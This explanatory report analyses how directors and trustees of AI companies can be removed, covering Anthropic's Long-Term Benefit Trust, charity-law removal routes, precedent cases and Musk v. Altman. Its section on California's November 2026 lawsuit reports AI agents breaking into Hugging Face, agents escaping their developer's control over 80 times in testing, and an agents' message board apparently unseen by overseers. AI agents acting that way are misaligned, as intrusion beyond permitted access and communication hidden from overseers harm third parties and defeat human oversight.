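In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can enforce its terms. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries. According to a passage Stein-Perlman quotes from an article by the trust's designers, they therefore gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not know what this meant in practice.

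Large, long-standing investors are probably the people most likely to sue a trustee, even though the trust was supposed to be independent of their financial interests. The company could also sue, but its board would normally make that decision, and the trustees choose much of the board. Members of the public who think the trust has neglected its purpose seem to have no right to sue under the agreement.

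### The stockholders' power to change or end the trust

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without proving that the trustees did anything wrong. In 2023 Anthropic called this power a failsafe and said that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, because the company expected to have learned more by then and the stakes would be higher.

Anthropic's charter in 2024 contained thresholds of this kind. One route required 75% of the voting stock at first, and 85% from a year after the trust gained the last of its planned seats. Press accounts of the 2026 prospectus also give a figure of 85% of the voting power, but the votes are now distributed differently, because a single share carries half of the general voting power.

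If the Class F share counts toward the 85%, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9). Some of those votes would be their own. According to the holdings that Financial Express lists, the seven founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, or roughly 9% of the company. Other investors have less than half of the votes, so they could never reach 85% without Founder LLC. Stockholders could therefore no longer overrule the trust without the founders' agreement.

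Low turnout would make this harder. If the rule counts all existing votes, including those not cast, and holders of 80% of the Class A shares take part, about 87% of their votes would have to favor the change. The founders would struggle to get that much support if the trustees publicly objected.

If the Class F share does not count, 85% of the Class A shares would be needed. The founders could not come close to that alone, but with about 9% of the shares, they would need only a few allies to protect the trust by keeping everyone else below 85%.

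Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary shares alone are unlikely to give them enough votes, since employees would need to own a very large part of the company to supply the missing 35%. The votes probably come from the Class E stock that Anthropic planned to issue to employees other than the founders. This stock has no economic value and votes only on certain matters, which would plausibly include the trust's future.

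At OpenAI in November 2023, employees could pressure the board only by threatening to leave. If this reading is right, Anthropic's employees would have votes in a similar dispute, and a trust that removed directors to slow the company down would have to persuade these employees, who also own shares, that the removal was justified.

Before the share sale, the charter's text gave the trust more protection. loops found nothing in the September 2026 version that let stockholders override the trust. That version allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops therefore presumed that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent was in the trust agreement. The charter alone could not settle how secure the trustees were.

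If the Class T stock ended or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. According to Reuters, Anthropic planned for this to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change." But the directors would only have to balance the mission with profits, and they would answer to investors at the next election, which is the situation the trust was created to avoid.

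### Whether the trust has real power

When Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, Anthropic had told the public only that a "supermajority" of stockholders could change it. He reasoned that if a few large investors could reach that threshold, the trustees would keep their power only until they did something those investors disliked. The investors might never have to vote, because the trustees would know they could lose their power. Anthropic could easily have published the percentage, so he suspected that the details would look bad.

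He said that someone who read the trust agreement might see at once that the trustees had no real power even on paper. He distinguished this from the broader worry that power on paper may not work in practice, as at OpenAI.

In 2023, Morley and his colleagues had already described the override as a failsafe against the trustees' own actions that also protects stockholders. Without it, a few people who choose their own successors could control a majority of the board of a company in which others have invested billions, and nobody outside the trust could correct them except through a lawsuit. That is a reasonable argument for having an override, but it leaves open Stein-Perlman's question about how many votes it should take.

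The newer figures resolve much of this concern. Stein-Perlman's greatest fear, that ordinary investors could cancel the trust whenever they disliked its actions, now looks mistaken. An 85% threshold is far too high for a few investors to reach against the founders' wishes. Many of the company's large business partners hold Class N stock, which generally has no vote, so they cannot simply use their stakes to threaten the trustees.

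The founders control three seats and are expected to control the committee whose consent the trust needs to appoint a fourth director. Together with their employees, they may also be able to overrule the trust entirely. The trust looks like quite strong protection against investors who want more profit than the founders do. But if the founders themselves come to care more about growth than safety, the trust can put three critics on the board and keep them there, but it cannot give them a majority without the founders' help.

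Even three directors can demand documents, vote against a decision and warn the trustees about what they find. Under the charter before the share sale, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, as loops reports. A trustee who learned of such a plan could replace directors before the company carried it out, but could replace only three without the committee.

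Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees would use their power in this way. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its trustees in October 2026 had backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. Bernanke may be an excellent judge of whether AI will disrupt the labor market, but he would need expert advice to decide whether a director had been careless about a model's safety tests. Bernanke's defenders could reply that directors of any company rely on experts, and that someone who has run a central bank is hard to intimidate.

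### Nobody removed so far

Neither Anthropic nor the press has reported that the trust removed a director. Luke Muehlhauser left the board in 2024 to focus on his work at the funder Open Philanthropy, according to a company announcement that Stein-Perlman quotes. Kreps resigned two years after the trust appointed him, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

There is also no public sign that anyone has forced out a trustee. Anthropic reported that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and that Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Of the five original trustees, only Shah was still serving in October 2026. By then Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he has one of eleven votes on removing the directors of OpenAI,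 Anthropic's main competitor.

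## Removal by courts, attorneys general and charity regulators

A court can remove a director even if everyone with a vote wants to keep them, but only for serious wrongdoing. Some regulators outside Delaware can act without a lawsuit, but they also need a stronger reason than disagreeing with the director's decisions.

### Who may ask, and what they must prove

| Law | Who can start the process | Grounds | Possible order |
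|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 225(c) | The corporation, or a stockholder or member on its behalf | A felony conviction or an earlier judgment of disloyalty, plus bad faith and a threat of irreparable harm | Removal |
| California, section 5223 | A director, the attorney general, or 20 members (fewer if they hold 10% of the votes) | Fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of a director's statutory duties | Removal and a temporary ban on re-election |
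| New York, Not-for-Profit Corporation Law section 706 | The attorney general or 10% of the members | Cause | Removal and a temporary ban on re-election |
| England and Wales, Charities Act 2011 | The Charity Commission, after opening an inquiry | Misconduct or mismanagement, and a need to protect the charity's property | Removal, which also disqualifies the person from running other charities |

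Since 2009, Delaware law has allowed the Court of Chancery to remove a director, but only in a second lawsuit that follows an earlier case. The earlier case must have ended in a felony conviction connected with the director's duties, or in a judgment that the director was disloyal to the corporation. Disloyalty covers self-dealing and knowingly ignoring one's duties, but not carelessness, however bad. Most lawsuits against directors settle, and a settlement doesn't count because it ends the case without a judgment.

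Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, the nonprofit's only members are its directors, so nobody outside the board could use section 225(c) against one of them. At OpenAI Group or Anthropic, a stockholder with only a few shares could in principle sue to remove a director under that section, if somebody had already won the earlier case against the director that it requires.

Under section 5223, a California court can remove a director in a single case, and a breach of the duty of care can be enough. The section is much broader than Delaware's rule, though it is written for nonprofits incorporated in California. New York's statute leaves the meaning of "cause" to the courts.

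The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, can remove a charity's trustee without a court order. While it investigates, it can suspend the trustee and appoint a manager to run the charity. The trustee gets notice of the removal and can appeal to a tribunal. The Commission can also disqualify people from serving as trustees. In 2022 it opened an inquiry into the Captain Tom Foundation, a charity named after a war veteran who had raised millions for health workers. Two years later it disqualified his daughter for ten years and her husband for eight.

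No regulator in the United States has a general power to remove a charity's directors. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can take away a charity's tax exemption, which may frighten a board into changing its membership, but it cannot dismiss directors.

### Why most people cannot sue

A charity may have too many beneficiaries to identify. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and says the state's attorney general represents them. If every beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend its money on lawyers instead of its purpose, so courts have traditionally left enforcement to the attorney general.

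Employees and members of the public can complain to the attorney general, but they usually can't go to court over how directors run a charity. Donors mostly can't either, since they give up control of the money when they give it. A donor who attached an enforceable condition to a gift may be able to sue over that condition, but enforcing it does not remove a director. A California appeals court allowed such a suit in 2005, in a dispute about a gift to the University of California, Los Angeles.

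California's attorney general can also authorize a private person, known as a relator, to sue in the public's name. The relator may pay for the case, but the attorney general still decides whether it can be brought.

Dissenting directors are in a much better position. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees objected that the majority was turning it from a school of osteopathy into an ordinary medical school. The California Supreme Court let them sue, reasoning that the attorney general might not learn of a problem that trustees could see. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who sues and then loses her seat can continue the case, so a majority cannot end a lawsuit by failing to re-elect the director who brought it. In Delaware, by contrast, Bishop Gassis lost the right to challenge who else was on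 the Sudan Relief Fund's board when he was removed from it.

Groups that challenged OpenAI's restructuring depended on California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, because they could not on their own ask a judge to remove a director. In April 2025 more than 50 organizations petitioned him to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). Their petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, had to include a section establishing his authority over OpenAI's charitable assets. A year later a coalition that included the Economic Security Project asked him to reopen his agreement with the company and review whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance was independent enough.

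An attorney general also has interests besides a charity's mission. OpenAI's agreement with Bonta commits it to keeping its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties, and begins with several paragraphs on jobs and tax revenue. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that AI companies brought $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money gives any California attorney general a reason to hesitate before unsettling OpenAI's leadership, although Bonta did sue the company in November 2026.

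Charity law gives the attorney general less power over Anthropic, which is not a charity. The designers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust gave the right to enforce the trust's terms to the company and certain stockholders. The trustees are probably more likely than any public official to remove an Anthropic director who neglects the mission.

### Four boards that the authorities changed

| Organization | Who acted | Who left | Time taken |
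|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi University, 1997 | New York's Board of Regents | 18 of 19 trustees, by order | About 16 months from the petition |
| Bishop Estate, Hawaii, 1999 | A probate judge, at the request of the attorney general and under pressure from the IRS | All five trustees: four by temporary removal and one by resignation | About 21 months from the start of the investigation |
| Hershey Trust Company, 2016 | Pennsylvania's attorney general, by agreement | Five directors, in stages | Several months of pressure before the agreement |
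| National Rifle Association, 2024 | New York's attorney general, a jury and a judge | The chief executive, by resignation; no directors | More than four years from lawsuit to final judgment |

The Adelphi case went through a regulator rather than a court. New York's Board of Regents, which oversees education in the state, can remove trustees for misconduct or neglect of duty at any university it has chartered. In October 1995, a group of professors and other critics petitioned it to do so at Adelphi. The university's president was earning more than $800,000 a year in pay and benefits while enrollment fell, and two trustees had business dealings with the university. After a panel held hearings, the Regents removed almost the whole board on February 10, 1997 and appointed replacements, who dismissed the president within weeks. The petitioners had no vote, and they succeeded only because the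 Regents have this unusual power.

The Bishop Estate, a charitable trust worth billions of dollars, funded schools for Native Hawaiian children. Its five trustees each received close to $1 million a year. In August 1997, five prominent citizens published an essay accusing the trustees of mismanagement, and the governor asked the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. Two of the trustees also sued to remove a third, Lokelani Lindsey, partly over her treatment of the schools' staff and students.

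A judge removed Lindsey permanently on May 6, 1999. The next day another judge temporarily removed her and three others and accepted the resignation of the fifth. The judge did not have to decide every accusation against them first, because the IRS was threatening to revoke the trust's tax exemption if they stayed. All five had given up their posts for good by the end of the year. Bronster lost her post before they did, because the state senate voted 14 to 11 in late April against confirming her for a second term. Many people blamed the investigation for that vote, which suggests that suing a powerful board can put an official's own job at risk.

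The Hershey Trust Company resembles the OpenAI Foundation more closely than the others do. It manages the fund that supports a school for poor children, and through that fund it controls most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general accused the board of breaking a 2013 agreement on matters such as pay and conflicts of interest, and threatened to go to court. The two sides settled in July 2016, so no judge had to decide whether any director's conduct justified removal. The settlement required five directors to leave and the board to accept limits on pay and a ten-year limit on service.

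New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, in August 2020 over lavish spending by executives. She asked the court to dissolve the organization, but the judge rejected that claim in 2022. Wayne LaPierre, who had run the NRA for three decades, announced his resignation days before the trial began in January 2024. In February the jury found that he had cost the group $5.4 million and that there was cause to remove him, though he had already left. It also found that the NRA's general counsel, John Frazer, had breached his duties, but it did not find cause to remove him.

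In July the judge barred LaPierre from any paid position at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor. The final judgment followed in December. The NRA's 76 directors, who had been responsible for supervising LaPierre, kept their seats unless members voted them out or they chose to leave.

In all four cases the authorities could cite high pay, personal expenses, or deals with insiders. A judge can review such transactions without deciding what a charity's mission requires.

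### What California can enforce against OpenAI

The memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General in October 2025 gives the state several ways to monitor the company, but no power to remove a director. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or stated mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year.

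Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and if OpenAI breaks one of these promises, the attorney general can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. A judge could, for example, order the company to give a missing notice or hand over information. Even with notice, however, the attorney general can stop a bad decision only by finding legal grounds to challenge it within the three weeks or soon after.

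The memorandum also states that the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". California's law on supervising charities covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, so Bonta could still sue the Foundation's directors for misusing charitable assets. It is less certain that a California court would remove a director of a Delaware nonprofit, because courts usually leave questions about who sits on a board to the state of incorporation. Delaware's attorney general would not face that objection, but section 225(c) does not list her among those who can apply, so she would have to rely on the Court of Chancery's more general authority over charities.

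### Musk's request to remove Altman

On April 7, 2026, three weeks before the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and to remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. No attorney general had asked for these removals. Musk made the request in the *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, and his lawyers cited two California cases. In 2018 a court removed the directors of the Wounded Warriors Support Group after a jury verdict and appointed a receiver to take charge of the organization on the court's behalf. In 2013 directors of Help Hospitalized Veterans lost their seats under a settlement.

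OpenAI (2026) answered three days later that California's attorney general had brought both cases. Its lawyers argued that under section 5223 only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal, and that Musk was a former donor who had left the board years earlier. They also complained that he had never asked for a director's removal before, and that the judge had already dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf. They did not raise another possible objection, that section 5223 was the wrong law for a Delaware nonprofit.

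Musk relied on a different provision, section 5142, which lets a court correct or "otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. Its list of possible plaintiffs is longer than the one in section 5223 and includes people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets. The judge had let his charitable trust claim go to trial, so his argument had some chance. But if section 5142 let a donor with such an interest have directors removed, the shorter list in section 5223 would lose much of its purpose.

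Musk lost on May 18 because he had sued too late, so no court decided the merits of his claim. The jury reached an advisory verdict in less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The time limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring such a claim, so the same delay might not have defeated a case by the state.

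A year before the trial, Bonta's office refused to join Musk's lawsuit, saying it did not see how the case served the public interest (Mathew 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk therefore went to trial without the attorney general, the only outside plaintiff whose right to seek a director's removal OpenAI's lawyers accepted.

After the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* described the case as headed there. His company xAI was also pursuing an appeal that summer, in a separate dispute over trade secrets, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). If Musk wins on the time limit, he will still have to show that he is entitled to ask for Altman's removal, and then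 that Altman's conduct justifies it.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unidentified defendants whom the state could name later, but it does not name any director. Its two legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance, are not part of charity law.

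The lawsuit does not appear to seek any change of directors. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders against the conduct, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The phrase "other equitable relief" could cover more, and California's unfair competition law allows a court to appoint a receiver. But it would be surprising for a judge to replace a charity's board in a case that never accused its members of breaching their duties.

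Part of the complaint comes close to that accusation. Bonta blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The Foundation, the charity that controls the company, exists to make AI safe and beneficial. If he is right, its directors failed at their main job, or at least did not know enough to do it. But to remove a director, the state would have to prove what that person knew and did. An unfair competition claim is probably easier to win, because it can succeed on the company's conduct alone.

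The penalties would put little pressure on the individual directors who supervised the company, because the Foundation would pay and they would keep their seats. At $2,500 per violation, even a million violations would cost the charity $2.5 billion, or slightly more than 1% of a stake worth close to $200 billion.

The state may also lack the evidence for a case against particular directors. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this. He told the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published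 detailed reports. He also said every major AI lab faced the same problem.

Four private groups filed their own case that month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the consumer group Public Citizen joined, is against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business as well as OpenAI and its Foundation. Unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue if the conduct cost them money or property, whereas charity law usually doesn't let outsiders sue. The four groups want an injunction that would change how the companies behave but not who sits on their boards.

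### Misconduct, poor judgment and drift

Suppose a director of the OpenAI Foundation supports releasing a profitable AI model that did badly on its safety tests. The director has read the results, listened to the engineers and honestly concluded that the model is safe enough. A Delaware court would almost certainly not treat the decision as disloyal, even if it turned out to be terrible. Courts presume that directors who inform themselves and have no personal stake in a decision are acting properly. Without that presumption, few sensible people would serve on a board that makes risky decisions.

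The case would be very different if the director had secretly invested in a company that would profit from the release. It might also be different if an email showed that the director, as a member of OpenAI Group's board, had argued for the release because the company needed revenue before a stock market listing. The company's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission in decisions on safety and security. Delaware law treats knowingly disregarding such a duty as disloyalty, and a judgment that the director did this could make removal possible under section 225(c).

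The rule therefore lets a court act on one kind of drift from the mission, but someone would need evidence of why the director voted as they did. A director who cares mostly about revenue can usually find a safety expert who supports the release, and may sincerely believe that expert.

Extreme neglect can also count as disloyalty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose listeria-contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The board had allegedly made no real effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's directors could point to their Safety and Security Committee, which has delayed models. A plaintiff would then have to prove that the directors knowingly ignored warnings, and the committee could not have ignored the agents' message board if it never heard about it.

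Courts have better tools than removal for some disputes over a mission. The trustees in *Holt* wanted an order to stop their college from changing its purpose, which would have protected the purpose without requiring the court to decide whether anyone deserved to lose a seat. But such orders work best when a board takes one clear step, such as changing what a college teaches. If a company spends slightly less on safety every quarter, there may be no single decision for a judge to stop.

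Wider grounds for removal would catch more of these failures, but they would also give attorneys general more power over decisions that belong to the board. In 2002 the Hershey Trust planned to sell the chocolate company so that the fund for its school would depend less on one stock. The sale was deeply unpopular in the company's hometown, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, won a court order stopping it. He may have been right about the school's interests, but the order more clearly served voters who feared for local jobs. An attorney general who could remove directors for poor judgment could put similar pressure on a board that delayed a popular AI product.

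### What the threat of a lawsuit can win

Counting only court-ordered removals understates what attorneys general achieve. Five Hershey directors agreed to leave, and LaPierre resigned just before his trial. A director who expects months of questions about pay and expenses may prefer to resign, and the attorney general avoids the risk of losing in court.

OpenAI also made substantial concessions without a lawsuit, including dropping its original plan to end the nonprofit's control. California Attorney General Bonta investigated for a year and a half, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) credits the negotiations with concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own lawyers and financial adviser for a review that lasted more than a year. The two officials secured 20 concessions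 by Not For Private Gain's count, and a judge hearing a case against one director could not have ordered most of them.

None of the concessions required a particular director to leave the nonprofit's board. The closest was a promise to appoint a second director who would serve only on that board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment satisfied that promise, but concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control and "not the intent". The attorneys general can enforce the number of directors they bargained for, but they did not bargain for a board majority independent of the company and can't sue for one now merely because they would prefer it.

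The attorneys general also had more leverage in 2025 than they are likely to have in an ordinary year, because OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise money, and they could have delayed or blocked the plan. A stock market listing might give them similar leverage, especially if OpenAI wants to change the Foundation's special voting rights and has to notify California first. Otherwise, their leverage depends on whether a director has done something that would look bad in court. A director who has taken no improper payments and honestly believes in a faster pace for AI has little reason to resign, and would probably win at trial.
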